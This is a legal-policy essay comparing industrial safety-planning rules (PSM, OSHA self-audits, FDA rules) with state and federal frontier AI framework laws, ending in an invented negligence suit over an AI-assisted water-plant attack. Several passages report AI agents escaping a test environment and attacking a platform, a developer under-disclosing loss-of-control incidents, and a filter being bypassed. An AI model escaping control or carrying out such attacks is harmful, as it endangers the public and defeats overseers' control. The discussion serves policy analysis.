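PSM requires the refineries it covers to plan. If planning costs $50,000 in that example, the firm loses $150,000 on average by planning, so it will plan only if it expects to lose more than that without a plan. The $6,300 penalty for the uninspected unit in Delek's case suggests that routine OSHA fines are too small on their own to persuade a refinery to plan. But a refinery with no plan also faces lawsuits after an accident, and jurors are unlikely to think well of a company that never studied a dangerous process. Liability therefore gives the firm reason both to write a plan and to keep it vague.

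Regulators can also set minimum contents for plans. Under EPA's Risk Management Program rule, operating procedures must cover eight subjects, including emergency shutdown and the consequences of departing from normal conditions. A firm's lawyer can't delete those subjects, although the firm can still cover them badly. A more detailed rule would leave less room for evasion, but Coglianese and Lazer warned that it would also remove the flexibility that makes this kind of regulation useful. Officials can also approve plans in advance. When Coglianese and Lazer were writing, Canada did this for fish processors, while FDA, which had fewer resources, checked American processors' plans only afterwards.

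A refinery might reasonably decide that a vague procedure is safer in court than a detailed one. A missed step in a detailed procedure is easy to prove, but if the procedure says only "flush as necessary," the mechanic would have to find and pay an expert to testify that competent refineries list the steps. The vague procedure can still look bad to a jury, because it gives the refinery little to show that it was careful.

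Some lawyers doubt that their profession gives such advice. Moller (2015), a maritime lawyer, wrote that "no capable attorney" would tell a client not to investigate accidents or near misses. He is probably right, but a firm can investigate thoroughly and still write a guarded report.

These replies are strongest for the parts of a plan that the law requires and an inspector can check. They are weaker for the second flush, which the refinery could drop without breaking any rule. But under the Indiana Supreme Court's decision in Wright's case, a jury cannot treat a firm's internal rule as the legal standard, so a firm that knows this has somewhat less to fear from writing a strict one.

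### What the studies measured

The best evidence that mandatory planning reduces harm concerns pollution. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied planning laws for toxic chemicals that 14 states adopted in the 1990s. Using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, she compared changes at plants that had to plan with changes at plants that did not. Plants that had to plan reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

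This design is much better than a before-and-after comparison, because the other plants give some idea of what would have happened without the laws. Its main weakness is that the plants reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of similar programmes, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify the figures.

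Massachusetts required plants to write a pollution plan but not to carry it out. About 80% of the plants in one survey still reported completing at least some of the projects they identified, according to Coglianese and Lazer. The state attributed an 87% fall in toxic emissions partly to the law, but many other New England states also beat the national average without a comparable law. A firm has less to fear in court from a plan it has no legal duty to follow, so even a clear success in Massachusetts might not be repeated under PSM.

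Meat and poultry plants must write food-safety plans and follow them. After these rules took effect in the late 1990s, Salmonella in government samples fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. But in-depth Department of Agriculture reviews of 47 plants in 2000 and 2001 found significant violations at 44, of which 42 had incomplete hazard analyses. Firms that fear their plans will be used against them might well leave hazards out, but inexperience could have produced the same gaps, because the rules were only a few years old.

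The evidence on PSM is much weaker. Coglianese and Lazer cited a 40% fall in damage claims in the chemical industry between 1987 and 1997, but OSHA adopted the standard in 1992, so half of that period came before it. They acknowledged that such figures do not control for other causes. The National Academies, in a 2018 report on high-hazard industries, noted that a regulation's effect on catastrophic risk is difficult to measure. For example, an industry might have five major explosions in the ten years before a rule and three in the ten years after. Even if the rule did nothing, chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable more than a third of the time.

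None of these studies isolates the effect of tort exposure on what firms write. In Bennear's study, for example, injured people could sue both groups of plants. To isolate the effect, a researcher would need to compare similar firms' documents before and after a change in whether plaintiffs could use them. Claims that lawsuits have or have not made safety plans worse therefore rest mostly on reasoning about incentives.

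### A privilege for self-criticism

Some courts have accepted the incentive argument without such evidence. In Bredice v. Doctors Hospital (1970), a federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., refused to let a patient's lawyers obtain the minutes of meetings at which hospital staff reviewed patient care. The judge thought doctors would not criticise their colleagues frankly if their words could be used in a malpractice suit. By 1995 most states had statutes protecting medical peer review, according to a decision reported in the Environmental Law Reporter (1995).

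Companies then claimed a similar privilege, the privilege of self-critical analysis, for their safety reviews. The leading decision against them is the Ninth Circuit's *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992). Dowling, first mate on a cruise ship, slipped on the deck in 1988 and hurt his back. He blamed oil leaking from a mooring-line fitting. He asked for a year's minutes of the ship's safety committee, but the company produced only heavily edited extracts from four meetings. The trial judge let it withhold the rest as privileged, and the jury found that the company had not been negligent.

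Judge Hall ordered a new trial. She thought companies would keep reviewing safety because they want to avoid accidents, lawsuits and a bad reputation. She also doubted that the reviews were confidential, since there is little point in learning about a hazard on a ship and keeping it secret. The minutes could be invaluable to Dowling because they might show what the company knew about the leak and whether it had sent anyone to repair it.

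Her prediction about companies' behaviour had no more data behind it than the opposite prediction in Bredice. She pointed out that car makers kept testing their vehicles after a notorious Ford cost memorandum led to huge punitive damages. This suggests lawsuits do not stop safety tests, but it is little evidence of whether engineers wrote as frankly afterwards. Her argument about Dowling's need for the minutes is stronger, because without such records a company can deny knowing about a danger that its own committee discussed every month.

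The Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to voluntary, routine reviews done before an accident. Hall thought disclosure was more likely to discourage frank investigations after an accident than frank reviews before one. She did not disagree with a Pennsylvania judge who had protected the opinions and recommendations in a railway's accident report. She also suggested it might be unfair to make a firm hand over damaging assessments the government had forced it to write.

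That last remark may not help a refinery, even though PSM requires its hazard analyses, because the argument about candour is weaker for required documents, as it is for PSM accident investigations. The refinery would also struggle to show that it had kept the analyses confidential, as the privilege normally requires, because OSHA's standard gives employees and their representatives access to them and to all other information that PSM requires employers to develop. Neither the Supreme Court nor the Ninth Circuit has adopted the privilege, so a refinery that wants to keep its analyses from juries would probably need a statute or regulation like the one that shields passenger railways.

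### OSHA's bargain over voluntary audits

Employers made the same argument to OSHA, fearing that inspectors would use their audits to prove wilful violations. In a letter, OSHA (1996) agreed that audits were valuable but refused to give up access to them, because it needed the results to tell which safety programmes were effective.

Four years later, OSHA (2000) adopted a compromise for voluntary audits. Truckinginfo's *OSHA access to self audits necessary for enforcement* lists its main promises:

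- Inspectors will not routinely ask for audit reports, but may do so if they have reason to believe that a particular hazard exists.
- OSHA will not cite a violation that the employer found through an audit, if the employer has corrected it and taken steps to prevent another.
- It will not use the audit to prove wilfulness if the employer is responding to the hazard in good faith.
- It will treat prompt action after an audit as evidence of good faith, which can reduce a penalty.

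An employer whose safety programme includes such audits can receive a reduction of up to 25%, according to FindLaw's *OSHA Won’t Routinely Request Employer’s Voluntary Self-Audits Of Workplace Safety and Health*.

This approach has an advantage over a privilege because most of the benefits depend on the firm fixing the problem. A privilege would have protected the cruise line's minutes even if the committee had discussed the leak for a year and done nothing. But the policy governs only OSHA's own conduct, so it does not stop an injured worker from demanding the audit in a lawsuit. It also does not cover the compliance audits that PSM requires, and states that run their own safety agencies did not have to adopt it.

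### Would AI developers stop looking?

The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that the incentive to avoid testing is a particularly serious problem for companies building the most advanced AI models. A developer that tests for a danger may create evidence that its model can cause harm and that its managers knew. The evidence about managers could support punitive damages. A developer that never runs the test creates neither kind of evidence. Other manufacturers have the same incentive, but regulators often push them to test and report. Ramakrishnan writes that AI developers face no comparable regulation, although he acknowledges in a footnote that California and New York now require safety protocols.

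He also thinks the consequences are worse for AI, because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. Outsiders do not yet understand risks such as a model evading human control or helping someone make a biological weapon. If fear of lawsuits makes developers less curious about these risks, there may be nobody else who can investigate them.

Liability can also affect how a developer releases a model. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, victims of a cyberattack may be able to use its logs to prove that the attacker used the model. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Publishing the weights can therefore carry less legal risk for the developer, even though it is the more dangerous kind of release. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly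 corrects this, because a jury may find that publishing the weights was itself careless. He does not think strict liability would help, because evidence of causation would then hurt the developer even more.

Early lawsuits suggest that liability also gives firms a reason to adopt stronger safety practices. In a suit over a teenager's suicide, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model into one week. In its answer, OpenAI relies on its testing and published results to argue that it took reasonable care. A developer that had tested less would have had a weaker defence. Ramakrishnan himself points out that, under a negligence rule, a company's lawyers can tell its managers that following best practice offers some protection.

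Chemical plants and drug makers offer a partial test of his argument, because they must investigate and injured people can still sue them. Despite decades of lawsuits, these companies still wrote down plenty of damaging material, such as Williams's 2006 hazard analysis at Geismar and the flare proposal by BP's engineers. But this evidence is biased, because hazards that engineers decided not to record rarely turn up in court cases.

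Those industries also show that firms may not investigate even when they have a duty to. BP and Amoco did not investigate most of the refinery's earlier close calls, and FDA's inspectors found no record that the New England Compounding Center had investigated the mould in its clean rooms. Cost and neglect explain these failures at least as well as fear of lawsuits does. Investigators could see what was missing in both cases because they knew what a competent firm would have done after a release of flammable vapour or a positive test for mould.

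Gaps in an AI developer's investigation are harder to see. PSM and CGMP investigations usually start with an event, such as a leak or a failed batch, whereas some of the AI risks that worry Ramakrishnan have not yet caused an accident. A developer could satisfy a general duty to investigate by running familiar tests and avoiding an unfamiliar test that might reveal something alarming. Coglianese and Lazer saw the same weakness in food safety, where a firm's expertise is most valuable for finding hidden hazards, but those are also the hazards it can most easily keep from inspectors.

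In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum still favour management-based regulation for AI, because the technology is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules. They warn that firms may produce plans in a "pro forma manner" unless regulators or outside auditors check them. Finding independent auditors may be difficult. According to Ramakrishnan, many of the leading outside evaluators once worked for the big developers, and their organisations depend on those companies for voluntary access to the models.

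He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that harmed someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, and perhaps also on one that had not hired independent investigators. This resembles Chief Justice Davis's rule about skipped hazard assessments in Ryan's case. Ramakrishnan doubts that such penalties would be enough, partly because a developer facing bankruptcy has little to fear from a larger judgment. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and give independent parties the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt.

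## How do the frontier AI framework laws compare with these older rules?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes the largest AI developers write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. As in PSM, the firm studies its own hazards and is then bound by its own document. But no official approves a framework before the developer uses it, no government inspector routinely checks it, and none of the laws sets a minimum level of safety. Unlike the OSHA and FDA rules, these laws let the public read the document.

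### Three similar statutes

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with a new version, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which shares most of its wording with California's law.

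Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, or on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins, another law firm.

All three laws apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Only developers whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must write a framework. Smaller developers must still publish a basic report with each new model and report serious incidents, but the main penalty clauses do not mention them.

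The computing threshold could cause disputes like the one over the Wynnewood boiler. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) pointed out in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that better algorithms let developers get the same abilities with less computing. If a model that injured someone fell below the threshold, its developer could argue that the law never required the developer to apply its framework to that model.

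The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. The central ones are how the developer sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies, and how it reviews those tests and protections before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover industry and international standards, outside assessment, updates to the framework, security for unreleased model weights, incident response, internal governance, and risks from the developer's own use of its models. New York's wording is slightly stricter, because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject.

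These subjects all concern "catastrophic risk", which the laws define in nearly the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

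| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to write, publish and follow a framework | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | None | From 1 January 2027, renewed every two years | From 1 January 2027, renewed every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
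| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Private right to sue for a violation | No clause on the subject | Expressly denied | Expressly denied |
| Existing duties and remedies | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |

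In all three states, a developer violates the law by breaking its own framework. A state attorney general therefore does not need the indirect route that Galassi described for refineries that break their own stricter rules. A developer that promises ten safety tests and runs nine can face a penalty even if a competitor promised only five.

FDA lets a drug maker depart from a written production procedure if it records and justifies the departure. The AI laws have no equivalent, but a developer can change its framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days, so the published version may be out of date for up to a month. In a lawsuit, the parties may first have to establish which version was in force on the day of the injury.

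Only Illinois requires an audit. Each year, an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer must check whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on frameworks. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material deviation. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. PSM, by contrast, lets the employer's own staff do the compliance audit. At trial, an outside auditor's report may be harder to use than a company's own memo, because the hearsay rule may exclude the report as proof of the deviation. The report could still be used to show that the developer knew about the problem.

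### Private suits and existing liability

New York's Act does not "establish, authorize or create a private right of action associated with violations", and the Illinois clause is almost the same. California's SB 53 has no comparable clause. Only the Attorney General may sue for its civil penalty, which leaves open whether an injured person could sue for damages directly under the act. That is unlikely, because the act lets employees who report dangers sue over retaliation and recover attorney's fees but gives injured members of the public no similar right.

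An ordinary negligence claim does not need a new right to sue, and each AI law has a savings clause that protects existing rights. The new duties are "cumulative" with those under other law, relieve nobody of other duties, and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so a developer cannot use the AI law to avoid liability under other law. OSHA's savings clause also forbids courts to read the Act in a way that would "enlarge" or "affect" liability, and the Third Circuit relied on those words when it rejected negligence per se in Ries's case. The AI clauses contain no such words, so they do not stop a plaintiff from using a violation as evidence.

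Legislators in California and New York seem to have expected negligence suits to continue. Both laws include a finding that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for an injury, which would matter much less if nobody could sue for damages.

Unlike SB 315, another Illinois bill would limit developers' liability. As introduced in February, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

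### The older rules side by side

In this table, the CGMP column describes the rules for medicines.

| | AI framework laws | PSM | Lockout/tagout | CGMP | Device approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum content | Ten subjects; the developer sets the thresholds | Hazard analysis, operating limits, maintenance and other listed elements | Steps to shut down, isolate, lock and test | Written production, testing and investigation procedures | Full account of design, manufacture and safety studies |
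| Agency approval | None | None | None | None for most factory procedures, though FDA reviews methods in new drug applications | Before sale, and before changes that affect safety |
| Inspection | No routine government inspection; private audit in Illinois | OSHA, plus the firm's own audits | OSHA, plus the firm's own annual check | FDA | FDA |
| Level of detail | Developer or model | Process and equipment | Machine | Product and batch | Component and manufacturing step |
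| Public access | On the developer's website, with redactions | Employees and their representatives | Not published | Not published | Manufacturing methods confidential |
| Freedom to revise | At will, with published reasons for material changes | After a management-of-change review | At will, within the rule | With the quality control unit's approval | FDA permission for changes that affect safety |
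| People protected | The public | Employees and contractors' workers | Workers | Patients | Patients |
| Accidents behind the rule | None on the scale the laws define | Bhopal (1984) and a Texas plastics plant (1989), among others | Repeated deaths and injuries during servicing | Sulfa tablets contaminated with a sedative (1941), among others | The Dalkon Shield |

OSHA could list what a lockout procedure must cover because it knew how machines had restarted and injured people. The frontier AI laws are less detailed largely because legislators had no comparable record of missed steps, since no publicly known AI incident has reached the scale that these laws define. Courts also have little to draw on. California's legislature found that major developers had already made frameworks an "industry best practice", but that practice is much vaguer than testing a relief valve every year.

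The AI laws treat approval more like OSHA's rules than like FDA's device system. ARI reports that the Trump administration has regularly been blocking frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. Even if a developer passes such a check, nobody has approved its framework as a binding specification, so the developer would struggle to claim the protection that premarket approval gave Medtronic in Riegel's case.

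### Broad promises and specific ones

A refinery mechanic can point to the line in the procedure about draining the pump casing, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack may find nothing so definite in the developer's framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to use "appropriate safeguards" for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. It releases such a model with a filter that blocks most dangerous questions, and an attacker gets past it. The victims would need an expert to testify that the filter was not appropriate, which is close to what they would have to prove without a framework.

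The victims would have an easier case if the framework had promised two weeks of outside testing for the filter before release and the developer had allowed only three days. They could prove the broken promise without evaluating the filter itself, although they would still have to show that the shorter test contributed to their harm. The laws allow both vague and specific promises, so they help plaintiffs most against developers that chose to be specific.

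### The threshold of 50 people

PSM also aims to prevent catastrophes, but it treats a release as catastrophic if it seriously endangers employees, regardless of how many people are hurt. The AI laws set a much higher threshold, which leaves out many of the injuries that people already sue over. For example, the teenager's suicide in the suit against OpenAI is not the kind of mass-casualty event that a framework must address.

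The threshold describes the risk that a developer must plan for, and a developer can breach its framework without causing that much harm. If it skips a promised protection against biological weapons and an attack then kills three people, it has still broken its framework. The developer could argue in court that the law was meant to prevent larger disasters. The victims' families could answer that the weapon was exactly the danger the framework addressed. They could also point out that the laws require a developer to report a loss of control that injures even one person, so legislators were not concerned only with mass casualties.

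### A plan that anyone can read

A patient whose heart wire breaks may lose her lawsuit because she cannot find out which specification the manufacturer failed to meet. Someone suing an AI developer can at least quote the developer's published framework in the complaint. With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

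But the public version may leave out trade secrets and security details. The developer must generally describe what it removed and must keep that information for five years. The full test results and internal messages that would show a breach usually remain private, and incident reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests. The plaintiff can still seek this material in a lawsuit, because none of the three laws protects it from discovery the way federal law protects passenger railways' safety analyses.

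Publishing a framework can also support claims that do not depend on negligence. All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about whether a large developer is following its framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A business that bought access to a model because of a published safety commitment might argue that the seller broke a promise, as the valsartan insurers argued about drug quality. But a hospital patient injured when a cyberattack cut the power probably never read the framework, so a claim that required reliance on it would fail.

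### Who holds the leash?

Coglianese and Crum favour management-based regulation because of AI's variety and speed. They compare it to a leash, which lets a dog explore while its walker keeps control. They prefer this to the popular metaphor of "guardrails", which are fixed and keep traffic on a known road, because fixing AI's route in advance could block useful applications. Since a leash works only while someone holds it, their argument depends on people actively overseeing the firms.

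The argument about variety fits AI as a whole better than it fits the framework laws, which cover a few large companies that build broadly similar models. A regulator could plausibly write some common rules for so small a group. The argument about speed is more convincing, since a test written into a statute one year could be useless for the next year's models.

The state laws leave developers fairly free to decide how strict their frameworks are. ARI calls the laws necessary steps but objects that they "do not guarantee that frameworks meet a standard of adequacy". ARI is campaigning for stronger rules, but the text of the laws supports its criticism. A developer must describe how it sets its thresholds, but no law specifies where to set them. A framework that honestly described weak protections might well satisfy the wording in California and Illinois. New York's regulator can make rules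 to implement that state's Act, although the examples in the text concern reporting and publication. Even the Illinois auditor checks compliance with the Illinois Act, which does not require the thresholds to be sensible.

ARI wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards for five areas of risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The regulator would update the standards regularly without reducing protection. Private auditors could eventually help check whether developers follow their frameworks, but only the government would decide whether a framework was good enough.

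Minimum standards would also help injured people, because a jury could compare a weak framework with them, much as it can compare a refinery's practices with published engineering codes. But a developer that met the federal standard could argue that it had been careful, or even that federal law barred states from demanding more. ARI anticipates these arguments and proposes that compliance create no immunity or presumption against liability, and that states remain free to set stricter rules.

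### Federal bills in December 2026

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees that day and no later action. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

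The bill would keep the duty to write, publish and follow a framework. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit. The very largest would also need a licensed private verifier to assess whether their protections ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. FDA similarly weighs a device's benefits against its harms. The verifier's assessment would partly answer ARI's criticism, although ARI wants the government to make that judgment.

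The bill would also limit state law. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes the aim as a uniform national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Existing laws are apparently covered too, since Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. An earlier draft from the same two sponsors would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The summary of the July bill mentions no time limit. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the bill turns one part of that earlier draft into legislative text.

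Section 9 would preserve "generally applicable laws", which should include negligence law. But the summary does not mention tort claims, and in Riegel's case the Supreme Court treated a negligence verdict as a state requirement. A developer could argue that a verdict against it for failing to publish a risk or report an incident imposes a new obligation that the bill forbids. Congress could avoid that dispute with an express clause like the one it wrote for railways after the Minot derailment.

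Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would impose a duty of care on developers, would let the government block the release of some unsafe models, and would override state AI laws. Nobody had published a text by 14 September. The Commerce Secretary might also gain the power to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected the bill to have difficulty passing but considered it the most likely route to legislation that year.

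The phrase "duty of care" comes from negligence law, but a duty that only the Commerce Secretary could enforce might not help injured people. The bill would need to settle whether victims could rely on that duty, and whether the state laws it overrides include tort law. A House Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier for victims to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

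## Which of these precedents could be carried over to an AI developer?

Most of these precedents would help an injured person show that an AI developer was careless, but few would help prove that the carelessness caused the injury, which is likely to be the hardest part of such a case.

The following case is invented. A large California developer promises in its published framework that before each major release, outside security specialists will spend ten working days trying to get the model to break into industrial control systems. In February 2027 the developer is behind schedule, so it skips the test and releases the model. In June a user tells the model to attack a city's water treatment plant and leaves it running overnight. The model gets in and raises the dose of a caustic chemical. Thirty people suffer burns to the mouth and throat. One of them, a teacher, sues the developer for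 negligence in a California court.

### Is breaking the framework evidence of carelessness?

The teacher starts in a better position than a driver who breathes smoke from a refinery fire, because California wrote SB 53 to protect the public, while Congress wrote the Occupational Safety and Health Act to protect workers. SB 53 also lacks the words in that Act's savings clause that led the Third Circuit to reject negligence per se. The rule that jurors may consider a violation carries over, because if courts allow this for OSHA rules despite the savings clause, a California court has little reason to keep evidence of the skipped test from the jury.

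The plaintiff could also ask the court to presume that the developer was negligent. Section 669 of California's Evidence Code allows this when a defendant breaks a safety law that was meant to prevent this kind of injury and to protect people like the plaintiff. SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025), so she could point to a statutory violation. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful company trying to obey the law would have done, but that would be difficult if it skipped the test to save two weeks.

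Her position would be weaker if the user had directed the attack step by step. SB 53 addresses cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so the developer could argue that the legislature was not trying to prevent this kind of attack.

The rule on internal policies from Wright's case against Wal-Mart carries over in part. Jurors could read the framework, but they would have to ask what a reasonable developer would have done, because this developer may have promised more than reasonable care required. Competitors' practices would matter a great deal. If every large developer ran a similar test before release, skipping it would look careless whatever this developer had promised. If no other developer ran one, the teacher would need an expert to explain why a careful developer would have run the test.

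Which document contains the promise also matters. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the Midas Project, reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect, and kept its more detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. Gallagher called the compliance document "vague and discretionary". The Midas Project is a nonprofit watchdog that has accused several developers of breaking their frameworks. If the teacher's developer had made its promise only in a voluntary policy, she would have no obvious violation of SB 53 and would be left with the rule in Wright's case. Congress made the same distinction for railways when it preserved suits over plans that a railway had created "pursuant to" a federal regulation.

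Scholars have mostly discussed two kinds of evidence of negligence: violations of statutes and departures from industry standards. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a 2024 Lawfare article, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung expected courts often to treat breach of a protective statute as "powerful or even conclusive evidence" of negligence, and failure to meet safety standards as strong evidence. They wrote more than a year before California passed SB 53 and did not discuss a developer that breaks its own safety framework. Such a breach falls somewhere between the two, because SB 53 makes the framework binding but the developer alone chose what to promise in it.

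*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through negligence law. One example is a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner careless for lacking a working radio, although most tugboats had none. That decision would help the teacher if the developer argued that nobody else ran the test. But it shows only that an industry's habits may be too lax, which doesn't make a voluntary standard binding. In the cases that Hurwitz and Lu reviewed, courts mostly treated standards as evidence. The paper also uses the phrase "potential legal weight", which fits those cases better.

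### What did the developer know?

Workers who sued over the Geismar explosion could show jurors a hazard analysis that described the blocked relief path seven years before the vessel burst. The teacher can look for similar records, such as risk assessments, reports of earlier incidents and messages between staff, but the developer skipped the test, so there is no test result to find. BP also skipped a change review at Texas City, and lawyers there could use the plant's long history of close calls as evidence instead.

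Some AI developers now have a history of incidents too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in November California's attorney general sued the company. According to the complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. A plaintiff would want to see the records of all these incidents, but they would be weak evidence of whether a customer could use a released model to poison a water supply.

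The most useful document for the teacher would be a test report showing that the developer's previous model could break into control systems, or an engineer's warning in January that the new model probably could. Either would help her seek punitive damages, which in California require clear and convincing proof of something like conscious disregard for other people's safety.

Without such a document, she could borrow Chief Justice Davis's reasoning in Ryan's case that an employer that skipped a mandatory hazard assessment cannot deny knowing what the assessment might readily have revealed. The reasoning suits this developer well because the developer itself chose the test as the way to look for this danger, while Clonch may never have heard of the assessment rule.

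The holding in Davis is harder to carry over because it interprets a West Virginia statute that requires a worker to prove the employer's actual knowledge. In an ordinary negligence case, the teacher only has to show that the developer should have foreseen the danger, so she would need Davis's argument mainly for punitive damages. In 2015, the West Virginia Legislature also limited the rule to assessments that an employer had deliberately skipped. If a California court followed that version, the rule would apply if a manager ordered the assessment skipped to save two weeks, but not if it was missed because of a scheduling mistake.

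### A skipped test does not prove that the model was dangerous

Plaintiffs in device cases do better when they can name the exact requirement that the maker broke. The teacher can do so because the developer promises on its website "ten working days" by "outside security specialists", which is as definite as a requirement to weld at 400 degrees.

The plaintiff has less need to point to an exact requirement than patients suing over medical devices do, because no federal law comparable to the device statute covered AI models in early December 2026. She can also argue that ten days was too short, or that a careful developer would have noticed an overnight attack on a water plant and cut the user off. That would change if Congress passed a bill like the FRONTIER Act and courts decided that its limits on state law cover negligence verdicts. She might then have to show that the developer broke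 a federal requirement, and she could lose if the developer's promise was loosely worded.

Judge Goodwin accepted that the factory that made the drug Digitek had broken manufacturing rules for years, but he still ruled for the maker because nobody had shown that the patients took a defective tablet. By the same reasoning, a plaintiff who proves that an AI developer skipped a test it had promised to run has shown that the developer broke its promise, but not that the model was unsafe, because the model might have passed.

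But the teacher can investigate this much more easily than Digitek's patients could. Those patients had swallowed their tablets, and others from the same batch might have been sound. A developer normally serves the same model to all its customers, so specialists can run the missing test on any preserved copy. The filters around the model matter too, since developers change them often. If the developer has deleted the February version or cannot reconstruct its filters, a later test will prove much less. The teacher's lawyer should therefore demand as soon as possible that the developer preserve both.

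A plaintiff might prefer a claim that doesn't depend on carelessness, like the strict liability that drug makers face for manufacturing defects. Van der Merwe and colleagues noted that few courts had decided whether software is a product for this purpose, and that the most common answer was no unless the software was part of a physical object. Even a court that considered software a product might find no manufacturing defect, because the model was exactly the one the developer meant to release.

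### A framework that the developer rewrites after the attack

Suppose that in July 2027 the developer adds a sentence to its framework forbidding any release until a senior executive has signed the test report. California's section 1151, like Rule 407 in federal court, would bar the teacher from using the new sentence to prove negligence, even though anyone can read it online. The exception for changes that an agency orders should not apply, because SB 53 requires a developer to publish a material change but not to make one.

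The developer must also publish its reasons for the change. If it explains that staff skipped the February test because nobody had to sign for it, the teacher will want to read that explanation to the jury. Many federal courts would distinguish the explanation from the change itself, as they do with an investigation report after an accident, though a judge might cut the parts that reveal the new rule. California courts would have to decide how far to follow the federal courts.

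If the developer responded to the attack by deleting its promise to test, Rule 407 would not bar evidence of the deletion, because dropping a test could not have made the June attack less likely. A judge might still exclude that evidence because it shows little about how carefully the developer acted in February.

### Would the test have prevented the injury?

A jury might readily agree that the developer was careless to skip its own test. The teacher must also prove that the test would have found the danger, that the developer would then have changed the release, and that the actual release caused her burns.

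Tests before release can find dangerous hacking ability. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that during expert-led testing, the model found unknown weaknesses in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. The teacher's experts could run the missing test on the preserved model. The developer would object that these experts already knew how the attack had worked, so a fair test would need specialists who had not studied it, working for ten days with the tools of early 2027. If those specialists failed to break into anything, the teacher would probably lose her case.

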